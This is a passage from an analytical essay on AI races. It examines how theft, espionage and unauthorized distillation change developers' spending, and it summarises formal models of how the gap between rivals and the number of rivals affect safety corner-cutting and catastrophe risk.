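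The threshold also depends on who gets the value that the winner loses. It is 64 percent if customers get that value through lower prices, or if the laggard takes it by copying but the leader never copies. In the second case, suppose a losing laggard takes 20 of the 100. Winning rather than losing is then worth 80 to each side, because the leader gets 80 or nothing and the laggard gets 100 or 20. But if whichever side loses copies the winner's product, each gets 80 or 20, so winning is worth only 60 more than losing. The winner must then keep more than 82 percent of the prize for leveling to raise spending.

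The fear of theft can reduce a leader's effort before anyone has stolen anything. Chen, Jungbauer and Lemus (2022), in *Eavesdropping and Innovation*, study a leader who is looking for a breakthrough that may not be possible. A rival can't make the breakthrough itself. But if it has secretly infiltrated the leader's computers, it learns of the breakthrough at once, and the two then race to turn it into a product. The leader becomes more pessimistic the longer the search fails, and gives up when the probability that the breakthrough is possible falls to

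$$\frac{k}{\eta V}$$

Here $k$ is the cost of a year's research, $\eta$ is the average number of breakthroughs per year if one is possible, and $V$ is what a breakthrough is worth to the leader.

Suppose that the breakthrough has a 50 percent chance of being possible, that $k$ is 10 and $\eta$ is 1, and that the finished product is worth 100. This example ignores interest and the cost of development. A leader who is sure that nobody is spying expects the full 100 from a breakthrough, and gives up after 2.2 years without one. A leader who is sure that an equally fast rival is spying expects only 50 and gives up after 1.4 years, so the chance of a breakthrough falls from 44 to 37.5 percent.

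Chen and colleagues also find that a bigger reward can lead to less innovation, because it attracts more spying. In the example, suppose that raising the product's value from 100 to 120 also raised the chance of infiltration from 20 to 60 percent. A breakthrough would then be worth 84 to the leader on average, down from 90, so the leader would give up sooner.

### Theft in place of research

A laggard may also steal what it would otherwise have worked out for itself. Suppose the unit costs are 1 and 4, and the laggard can steal up to three units at a cost of 1 each but must pay the usual 4 for any more. It steals three units and researches a fourth. It stops at 4 units, as before, because the next would still cost 4, and the leader still produces 16. The odds don't change, but the laggard now spends 7 instead of 16, so total spending falls from 32 to 23.

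If the laggard can steal as much as it likes at a cost of 1 per unit, it steals 25 units and total spending rises to 50. But only the leader's 25 goes to research, compared with 32 from both sides before the theft.

The effect of a theft therefore depends on what the laggard's next unit of output will cost afterwards. If the laggard still has to do the research for that unit in the old way, the theft mostly saves it money.

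The best evidence on this comes from East Germany. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) studied the information that East German informants in the West sent home between 1970 and 1989. The Stasi, the East German secret police, had recorded each item in a database that survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. Their 2017 working paper of the same title describes how they used keywords to assign most of the database's 189,725 items to 16 industries, though nearly a fifth of the items had no suitable keyword. They then compared the flow of information into each industry with later changes in its productivity gap with West Germany. Productivity here means how much an industry produces with a given amount of labor and capital.

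East German industries that received more stolen information caught up with West Germany faster. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without the espionage, East German productivity relative to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. The working paper's estimate was about half as large, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

A simple correlation could be misleading, because the Stasi may have sent spies to industries that were about to catch up anyway. To check this, Glitz and Meyersson used only the variation that came from informants already in place in 1970, and got a similar result. They also found no general link between the stolen information and West Germany's productivity gap with 18 countries that did not receive it.

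The espionage helped most in industries where East Germany was already close to the West. In the industries that were furthest behind, the working paper finds no clear effect, perhaps because engineers there could not use what the spies sent. Most of the benefit came from a small number of items that the Stasi had rated very valuable. East Germany could also fall further behind despite heavy theft. The Stasi targeted computers and electronics more than any other industry, yet West Germany's productivity lead there grew from 376 to 416 percent. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that it would have reached 562 percent without the espionage.

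Theft also seems to have replaced research. East German industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. Patents are an imperfect measure of research, since a firm can hardly patent an invention it stole, but the historian Kristie Macrakis had reached a similar conclusion from the Stasi's files. So a laggard can become more productive through theft while doing less research of its own.

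West German industries showed no drop in productivity or patents. This is weak evidence about how leaders react to theft, because East and West German firms mostly sold in separate markets, and the theft took few customers from its victims. AI developers are more likely to compete for the same customers.

### What a thief can take from an AI developer

A model's weights, the numbers a developer sets through training, are the closest thing to a finished product in AI. Anyone who copies them and has suitable computers can run the model without paying to train it. In the terms used here, stolen weights are mainly a head start. They can also make later work cheaper, because a capable model can write code and produce training data for its successor.

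Training methods include how to prepare data, which experiments failed and how to keep a large training run stable. A developer that steals them lowers its unit cost, because it can train its next model more cheaply.

In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. The developer doesn't need that model's weights and may learn little about how it was trained. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes that many developers legitimately distill their own models, or other developers' models with permission. It uses "adversarial distillation" to mean large-scale copying through unauthorized access on behalf of a foreign adversary.

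According to CNAS, a distiller can use the other model to write training examples, reveal its step-by-step reasoning, clean up existing data or grade the answers of the model in training. These uses fall between stealing a product and stealing methods. Copied answers bring the distiller closer to the other model, while a good grader can also make the distiller's further training cheaper. But part of this advantage lasts only while the distiller has access to the other model.

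None of these thefts gives the laggard more computing power. Suppose that stolen methods lower the laggard's unit cost from 4 to 1, but the laggard has only enough chips to produce 8 units. It produces all 8, and the leader's best response is to produce 20.3. Total output rises from 20 to 28.3, but total spending falls from 32 to 28.3. The leader spends more than before, while the laggard spends half as much because it can't produce more than 8 units.

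If a shortage of chips limits the laggard to $x$ units, where $x$ is no more than 25, total spending after the theft is $10\sqrt{x}$. This exceeds the 32 spent before the theft only if the laggard can produce more than 10.2 units, over two and a half times what it produced before. A theft of methods can therefore reduce total spending when the laggard is short of chips.

CNAS reports that American export controls have left China with a large and growing shortage of computing power. Distillation relieves the shortage slightly, because the American company's computers produce the training data and Chinese developers can use their own chips for other work. IAPS's policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that the US government should deal with distillation and access to advanced chips together. The model gives a reason to do so, since what a thief can do with stolen methods depends on how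 many chips the thief has.

### The American response to distillation

On April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Asia Times quotes his memorandum as describing tens of thousands of proxy accounts used to avoid detection. The Next Web reported that the memorandum commits the government to sharing intelligence about these campaigns with American AI companies.

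A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the bill would require assessments of such attacks, create a public list of those responsible and authorize sanctions against them. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) estimated in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* that the bill would cost about $35 million through 2031. President Trump later ordered the military and intelligence agencies to protect advanced models from foreign theft, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

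Stopping theft would not necessarily make the race less intense. In the lottery examples, stealing methods raises total spending from 32 to 50, but copying a product lowers it from 40 to 30. A government may still have good reasons to prevent both, such as keeping dangerous capabilities away from a rival's military.

### How much copying explains

Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. CNAS cites an estimate by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that these exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the small units of text that language models process. For comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek fine-tuned its R1 model on 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples.

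CNAS says each developer's share of the copied text is orders of magnitude larger than this. An equal three-way split would give each developer 8 to 21 times as much, or about one order of magnitude. That is still a lot of text, but its volume is not a measure of how much it improved the models.

CNAS also argues that distillation must be benefiting these companies, because otherwise they would be making a remarkable strategic error. The inference is reasonable, but it shows only that distillation is worth more to them than it costs, and it may cost very little. In the earlier example, the laggard gained from stealing three units but became no more likely to win.

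CNAS acknowledges that the effect is hard to measure. A direct test would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied data, and nobody outside the Chinese companies has the necessary data. Chinese models do better on tests of programming and science than on abstract puzzles. Distillation could produce this pattern, but so could a decision to concentrate on the most profitable skills. Kratsios himself wrote that distilled models don't match the full performance of the originals. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, his memorandum is a sign of American unease about China's progress, especially in open-source models.

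Chinese developers also have legal ways to learn from American ones. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) points out that Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and that DeepSeek built some versions of R1 on a model that Meta had released openly. The paper gives even more weight to OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI revealed little about how o1 worked, but its release in September 2024 showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. A ban on distillation would not have prevented this kind of learning.

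Estimates of the remaining gap are usually in months. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported in July 2026 that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks after he said this, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivaled the leading American models on important benchmarks.

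A lag in months doesn't translate directly into a gap in unit costs. A developer may be six months behind because its research is less efficient, it has fewer chips or it started later. It may also match a leader's existing model through distillation but still take much longer to produce the next advance. If so, its finished models would make the gap look narrower than it is.

### How leaders react

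In economic theory, a theft can lead the leader to spend either more or less. In the lottery, a theft of methods raises the leader's spending (from 16 to 25 in the running example), while a smaller prize lowers it.

Evidence from other industries mostly points to less spending. Kao and Tadepalli (2026), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, collected 164 publicly known cases of attempted espionage against American firms. Within five years, revenue and research spending at the firms that lost secrets fell by about 40 percent relative to other firms in the same industries. Firms that spies targeted without success had no such decline, which makes it more likely that the thefts caused the losses.

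This looks more like the effect of a smaller prize than of a closer contest. In the lottery example, if a theft of methods closed the gap completely, the prize would have to shrink to about 38 percent of its original value for the leader to cut its spending by 40 percent, from 16 to 9.6. A simpler explanation is that a firm that loses revenue has less money for research.

Kao and Tadepalli's result may not carry over to AI. In their 2025 draft, victims' research spending fell only in industries with many competitors. In industries dominated by a few firms, victims kept up their research, perhaps because they were still profitable enough to pay for it. These industries may be the better comparison, since only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models. Revenue losses were also largest in industries that spend little on research, where a stolen technology stays valuable for longer.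 The effect on research is less certain than the effect on revenue, because a direct comparison of successful and failed thefts showed no clear difference in research spending. The data also include only cases that became public.

Copying can also push firms toward new products. strategy+business' *When cyber pirates strike stick with innovation* describes a study of app makers in which piracy reduced the value of existing products but gave the companies a reason to create new ones. The article mentions similar findings for drug companies facing cheap generics. Total innovation need not fall in such cases, because firms may redirect their research.

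In AI, the evidence on leaders' reactions is anecdotal. According to Arbel and Tokson, Meta reportedly set up engineering "war rooms" to work out DeepSeek's techniques after the release of R1. Meta was evidently paying attention, but learning from a rival could replace some of Meta's own research as well as prompt more. In July 2026, Axios described American companies as scrambling to fight back against Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The startup Thinking Machines had released an open-weight model that week, and Nvidia was expanding its own range. But Thinking Machines must have started work well before Kimi K3 appeared, because developing a model takes more than a few days.

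Episodes like these can't isolate the effect of theft. R1 may have benefited from distillation, but DeepSeek also had its own research, openly available American models and the example of o1. When R1 was released, American companies faced a stronger rival, but they could also study its techniques, and their customers had a new alternative. Any of these changes could affect how much a company spends, even without theft.

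Reports of a company's reaction also rarely include what it had planned to spend before the news. Leading developers were already expanding, so higher spending after a rival's release may only continue an earlier trend. A company that didn't react would also attract less attention. A better test would compare a leader's planned and actual spending after a successful theft, after a failed theft, and after a rival caught up through its own research.

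## What models of AI races say about gaps and numbers

So far, effort has meant money or output. In most models of AI races, developers instead race harder by trading safety for speed. A developer that skips tests finishes sooner but is more likely to cause a disaster that harms everyone, including itself.

Cutting corners on safety counts as effort, because it raises a developer's chance of winning but has a downside. In several of these models, though, only the winner puts its system to use, so a developer that cuts corners and loses is no worse off for having done so. A poor chance of winning therefore gives a laggard less reason to hold back than it would in an ordinary contest. A company can also take more risk without spending more money, by moving engineers from testing to development.

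### When the best score always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models several teams competing to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own system works, 0 after a disaster, and $1-e$ if a rival's system works. Enmity, $e$, is how much the teams mind losing, and at $e=1$ losing is as bad as a disaster.

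Effort in this model is the safety that a team gives up. Capability is like a head start.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses a safety level of $s$, the laggard can overtake only by going just below $s-\Delta$. Winning this way is worth about $s-\Delta$ to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth $(1-e)s$. The leader takes only as much risk as it needs to make overtaking unattractive, so it chooses

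$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

or complete safety if $\Delta$ is larger than $e$.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.4, the leader's safety level is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20 percent. If the laggard narrows the lead to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. If it catches up, neither side takes any precautions and disaster is certain. Each equal reduction in the lead adds the same risk, whereas in the lottery contest most of the extra spending comes while the laggard is still well behind.

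Adding a team matters only if it changes the gap between the best two. A newcomer weaker than the second-best team has no effect, and one as capable as the leader has the same effect as the second-best team catching up with the leader. A newcomer far ahead of everyone would make the race safer. Spending followed the same pattern in the all-pay auction.

Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless find that more teams make the race more dangerous on average. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and some maximum $\mu$, so the best two teams tend to be closer together when there are more teams. The number of teams affects the danger only through this gap, which averages $\mu/(n+1)$ with $n$ teams. If $\mu$ and $e$ are both 1, the chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams, 75 percent with three and 83 percent with five.

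If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk of disaster. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0 to 1.3 percent. Only weak teams skip precautions in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1, skipping precautions does more to decide the winner, and the same increase in teams raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent.

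### When luck can decide the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of this setup but let the lower score win sometimes. Two states compete for a military technology. If their scores are $k_1$ and $k_2$, the first state's chance of winning is

$$p_1=\frac{\exp(mk_1)}{\exp(mk_1)+\exp(mk_2)}$$

where $m$ is decisiveness. At very high decisiveness, the leader's choice of safety approaches the formula in *Racing to the Precipice*.

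The solution is simplest when enmity is 1, because each state's payoff is then its safety level times its chance of winning. When both know the gap, each chooses a safety level of

$$s_i=\frac{1}{m\,p_j}$$

or complete safety if this is above 1. Here $p_j$ is the rival's chance of winning. The table shows the results for $m=5$.

| Leader's lead | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Leader's chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
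|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 80% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 69% | 47% |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 50% | 60% |

As the gap closes, the leader gives up most of its precautions, while the laggard becomes slightly more careful. A laggard that is far behind has little to lose by skipping precautions, since the risks it takes matter only if it wins. The leader changes more, so the total safety the two give up rises from 0.77 to 1.2.

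The result can reverse when luck matters more. At $m=2$, equal rivals take no risk, because a small lead in score isn't worth even a slight loss of safety. When one rival leads by 0.5, the leader still takes no risk, but the laggard lowers its safety to 0.78. The chance of disaster is then about 8 percent, and closing the gap would eliminate it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues mainly study what states know. States that learn they are close cut safety sharply, while those that learn they are far apart compete less. In their main example, publishing both sides' capabilities makes the race more dangerous on average only if $m$ is above 6. Espionage can therefore change how hard states race even if it reveals only each side's progress.

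They illustrate this with the space race. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that it was behind but close, and it launched its own satellite four months later. Most countries, by contrast, know they are far behind the nuclear powers and have not tried to build a bomb. These cases fit the prediction about competition but are weaker evidence about safety, because they mostly concern whether states competed and how fast they moved.

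### When a laggard can gamble

Unlike the previous two models, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, assumes that catching up makes a given piece of work safer. Two states learn about a dangerous technology in three steps, and at the third step they can use it safely. Until then, each state can wait or deploy what it has. In this model, racing means deploying too early.

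A state at the second step can deploy its most powerful version or a weaker one that it understands better. The weaker version is the best that a laggard at the first step has. In one example, a laggard that deploys this version runs an 11 percent risk of disaster, while a state that has caught up runs a 1 percent risk.

Catching up makes the laggard's gamble safer if it would have gambled anyway, but may give it a reason to start deploying if it would otherwise have waited.

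To see when tied states deploy early, let a disaster cost each state 1 and losing cost $e$, while winning costs nothing. Let $q$ be the chance that deploying the weaker version settles the race, by victory or disaster, and let $\delta$ be the risk of disaster for a state that has caught up. If both states wait, each wins half the time, so waiting costs $e/2$ on average. Deploying early avoids this cost with probability $q$ but adds a risk of $\delta$, so it is worthwhile if

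$$\frac{qe}{2}>\delta$$

Stafford and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the other risks and the pace of learning, there are three cases:

- If $qe$ is at most $2\delta$, nobody deploys early and there is no risk, whether or not the states are tied.
- If $qe$ is somewhat higher, tied states deploy early but a laggard waits. Catching up raises the risk.
- If $qe$ is higher still, even a laggard gambles. Catching up lowers the risk.

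Catching up therefore makes the race more dangerous when enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, and safer when enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good. These results describe the least risky equilibrium, but real states may fail to coordinate on it.

A version with three states compares races with one, two and three leaders. One leader and two laggards is the safest arrangement if enmity is low or the laggards' technology is poor. A three-way tie is safest if enmity is high and the technology is good, and two leaders with one laggard can be safest in between. The number of states stays at three throughout, so this comparison covers laggards catching up but not new states entering the race.

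Stafford and colleagues say only that they suspect more competitors would raise the risk, because each would be less likely to win by waiting. The calculation above supports this. With $n$ tied states, a state that waits loses $e(n-1)/n$ on average, so deploying early is worthwhile once $qe$ exceeds $\delta n/(n-1)$. This threshold falls from $2\delta$ with two states to $1.5\delta$ with three.

They also discuss a world in which states can't keep secrets from each other. Two hostile states with the same knowledge would take fewer risks than if one were behind. But leaks could also make a state that was too weak to compete strong enough to gamble, and a state that expects to lose its lead would have a reason to use it quickly.

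### When a leader can slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two competing firms would slow down without government involvement. In their model, each firm can develop at any speed from 0 to 1, at no direct cost. Its profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Safety research advances at a fixed speed between 0 and 1. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

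If the risk is low, the firms can't sustain restraint. If it is high, there is an equilibrium with restraint, and racing in all circumstances is no longer an equilibrium. If the risk is in between, both equilibria are possible.

In the equilibrium with restraint, a laggard always develops at full speed, which adds no danger because the danger depends only on the leading firm's capability. The leader decides whether to slow down and let the laggard catch up. Once they are level, both can keep pace with safety research if they are not already too far ahead of it.

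Fudenberg and Koh prove that widening the gap can make a leader race when it would otherwise slow down, but never the reverse, because a leader with a larger lead gives up more profit by letting its rival catch up. Narrowing the gap can therefore make the leader slow down, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* it makes the leader take more risk.

For example, suppose safety research advances at half of full speed and the leader's capability is exactly level with it. A firm at full speed adds one unit of capability per period. Each unit raises its own profit at a rate of 2 and lowers its rival's at a rate of 1. Firms discount future profits at a rate of 3 per period, and any lead over safety research brings a disaster risk of 0.75 per period. The leader then slows to half speed if it is less than about 0.13 units ahead of its rival, and otherwise races forever.

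The two firms' combined speed is 2 with a large gap, 1.5 with a small one and 1 when they are level, so closing a large gap would halve total effort. But the same numbers also allow another equilibrium, in which both firms always race and the gap makes no difference.

This kind of restraint is easier when each firm can see what the other has developed. If a firm's progress stays hidden for a while, the firm can build a lead while pretending to hold back, before its rival reacts. In the example, two level firms can keep up their restraint only if progress stays hidden for no more than about 0.27 periods.

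In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) studies a similar problem for a leading country and a laggard. Their agreement holds only if each has time to respond when the other cheats. The laggard starts six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the laggard has less and less left to learn, so it needs 12 months to catch up. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. In this model, restraint is harder to maintain between more similar rivals because detecting and responding to a violation takes time.

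### When more developers join

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people across a wide range of mental tasks. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms raises their total speed, because each firm shifts resources from safety to speed. It also raises the risk of disaster once AGI arrives. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect AGI's arrival to leave them worse off.

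If one company splits into two, the number of firms rises but the total pool of chips and researchers stays the same. A newcomer usually adds some of its own, so the result for a fixed pool isn't enough to determine the newcomer's effect. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving firms more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk when it arrives reverses at the critical number of firms.

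Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of developers. In the model, each developer chooses how reckless to be, and the chance of a catastrophe depends only on the most reckless developer's choice. If no catastrophe occurs, a Tullock contest decides the winner, with recklessness in place of output. The developers have equal ability but may value winning differently.

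A developer who is more careful than the most reckless one reduces its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. All the developers therefore end up equally reckless, and how reckless they are depends on the developer who values winning most.

With $N$ developers, the gain from being slightly more reckless than the others is proportional to

$$\frac{N-1}{N^2}$$

This is one quarter with two developers and two ninths with three, and it shrinks with each additional developer. The downside hardly changes, because a catastrophe is almost equally bad for a developer however many rivals it has. Developers are therefore most reckless when there are two of them, as long as none values winning more than avoiding a catastrophe. A single developer would be safest, since it has nobody to beat.

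The next table applies Polborn's formula to an example in which winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe, and the risk rises in proportion to recklessness.

| Developers | Chance of catastrophe, decisiveness 3 | Chance of catastrophe, decisiveness 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21.1% |

The result depends on who joins. If a third developer values winning twice as much as the first two, the chance of catastrophe at a decisiveness of 3 rises from 6.7 to 11.1 percent. The table's figures also apply only if the developers settle on the least reckless equilibrium. There is always an equilibrium in which every developer is completely reckless, because one developer can't make the others safer by holding back.

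The fraction $(N-1)/N^2$ is also the share of the prize that each of $N$ equal contestants spends in the lottery. As $N$ grows, each contestant spends less, but total spending rises. Recklessness follows the same pattern here. At a decisiveness of 3, going from two developers to ten reduces each one's recklessness by more than half but nearly doubles the total. More developers are safer in this model because the danger comes from the most reckless one. Adding developers would increase the danger if their risks added up.

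### A calibrated example

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies how adding labs affects racing, defined as the share of computing power that a lab puts into making its AI more capable. The model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The labs are equally able, each new one brings its own computing power, and arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize.

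| Labs | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The row for three labs is an assumption. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the value of arriving early so that three labs choose to spend half their computing power on research. The other rows are predictions that depend on these assumptions.

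A lab in this model slows down by another month only if doing so reduces the danger enough. With $N$ labs, the required reduction is

$$Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi$$

where $r$ is the monthly discount rate, $\kappa$ is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The required reduction is 5.0 percentage points of accumulated hazard with two labs, 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four. With more labs, there are more rivals to take the prize from.

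A second reason is that each lab in the main version causes $1/N$ of the total danger, so each newcomer reduces the others' shares. This keeps the total danger the same at a given pace but gives each lab less reason to be careful.

If each lab instead creates a fixed amount of danger of its own, the required reduction is 7.5 points with two labs, 8.3 with three, 8.0 with four and 7.5 with five. Each lab races hardest when there are three, and less hard as more join. This resembles Polborn's result, but total danger still rises because every lab adds its own.

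All the labs have the same ability, so the model has no leader or laggard in the usual sense, but one calculation approximates a gap between them. If one of three labs cuts its research almost to zero, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. Conversely, the leaders would speed up if a distant rival returned to the race.

Gan also finds that the labs would race much less if each published every discovery immediately. They would put only 0.06 percent of their computing power into capability research, because no lab could get ahead of the others. This is an extreme version of the effect of expected copying in races over time. Theft would not necessarily slow the race, because a thief shares nothing in return and usually gets only part of what its victims know.

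### Theft against entry

None of these papers directly compares catching up with adding a rival. *Racing to the Precipice* comes closest, because its formula for known capabilities applies to any number of teams. Under that formula, theft by the second-place team makes the race more dangerous, but a new rival does so only if it is more capable than the second-place team. Adding a rival as capable as the leader is as dangerous as letting the second-place team catch up completely.

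In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, theft raises the risk if the laggard was waiting beforehand and lowers it if the laggard was already gambling. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, theft can lead to restraint or have no effect on it, and the model has no third firm, so theft cannot be compared with adding one. In Polborn's model, developers have no ability gap for theft to close, so the only result is about entry.

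Extending the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues to three states allows a direct comparison. With an enmity of 1, each state still cares only about its own success, and the best safety level becomes

$$s_i=\frac{1}{m(1-p_i)}$$

because $1-p_i$ is now the chance that any rival wins. The table shows the chance of disaster at $m=5$.

| Leader's lead | No change | Gap closed | Second laggard joins | New peer joins |
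|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 56.6% | 60.0% | 67.2% | 68.0% |
| 0.5 | 47.2% | 60.0% | 58.7% | 64.2% |
| 1 | 16.9% | 60.0% | 29.5% | 60.5% |

The pattern is much like the one for spending in the lottery contest. When the gap is small, adding either a second laggard or a peer of the leader raises the risk more than closing the gap does. When the gap is large, closing it raises the risk about as much as adding a peer of the leader, and far more than adding a second laggard.

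In this example, theft gives the laggard finished capability without changing the cost of racing. It raises the risk at every gap in the table because the chance of winning depends on the difference between the scores, as in the all-pay auction. In the lottery, by contrast, copying a finished product lowered total spending.
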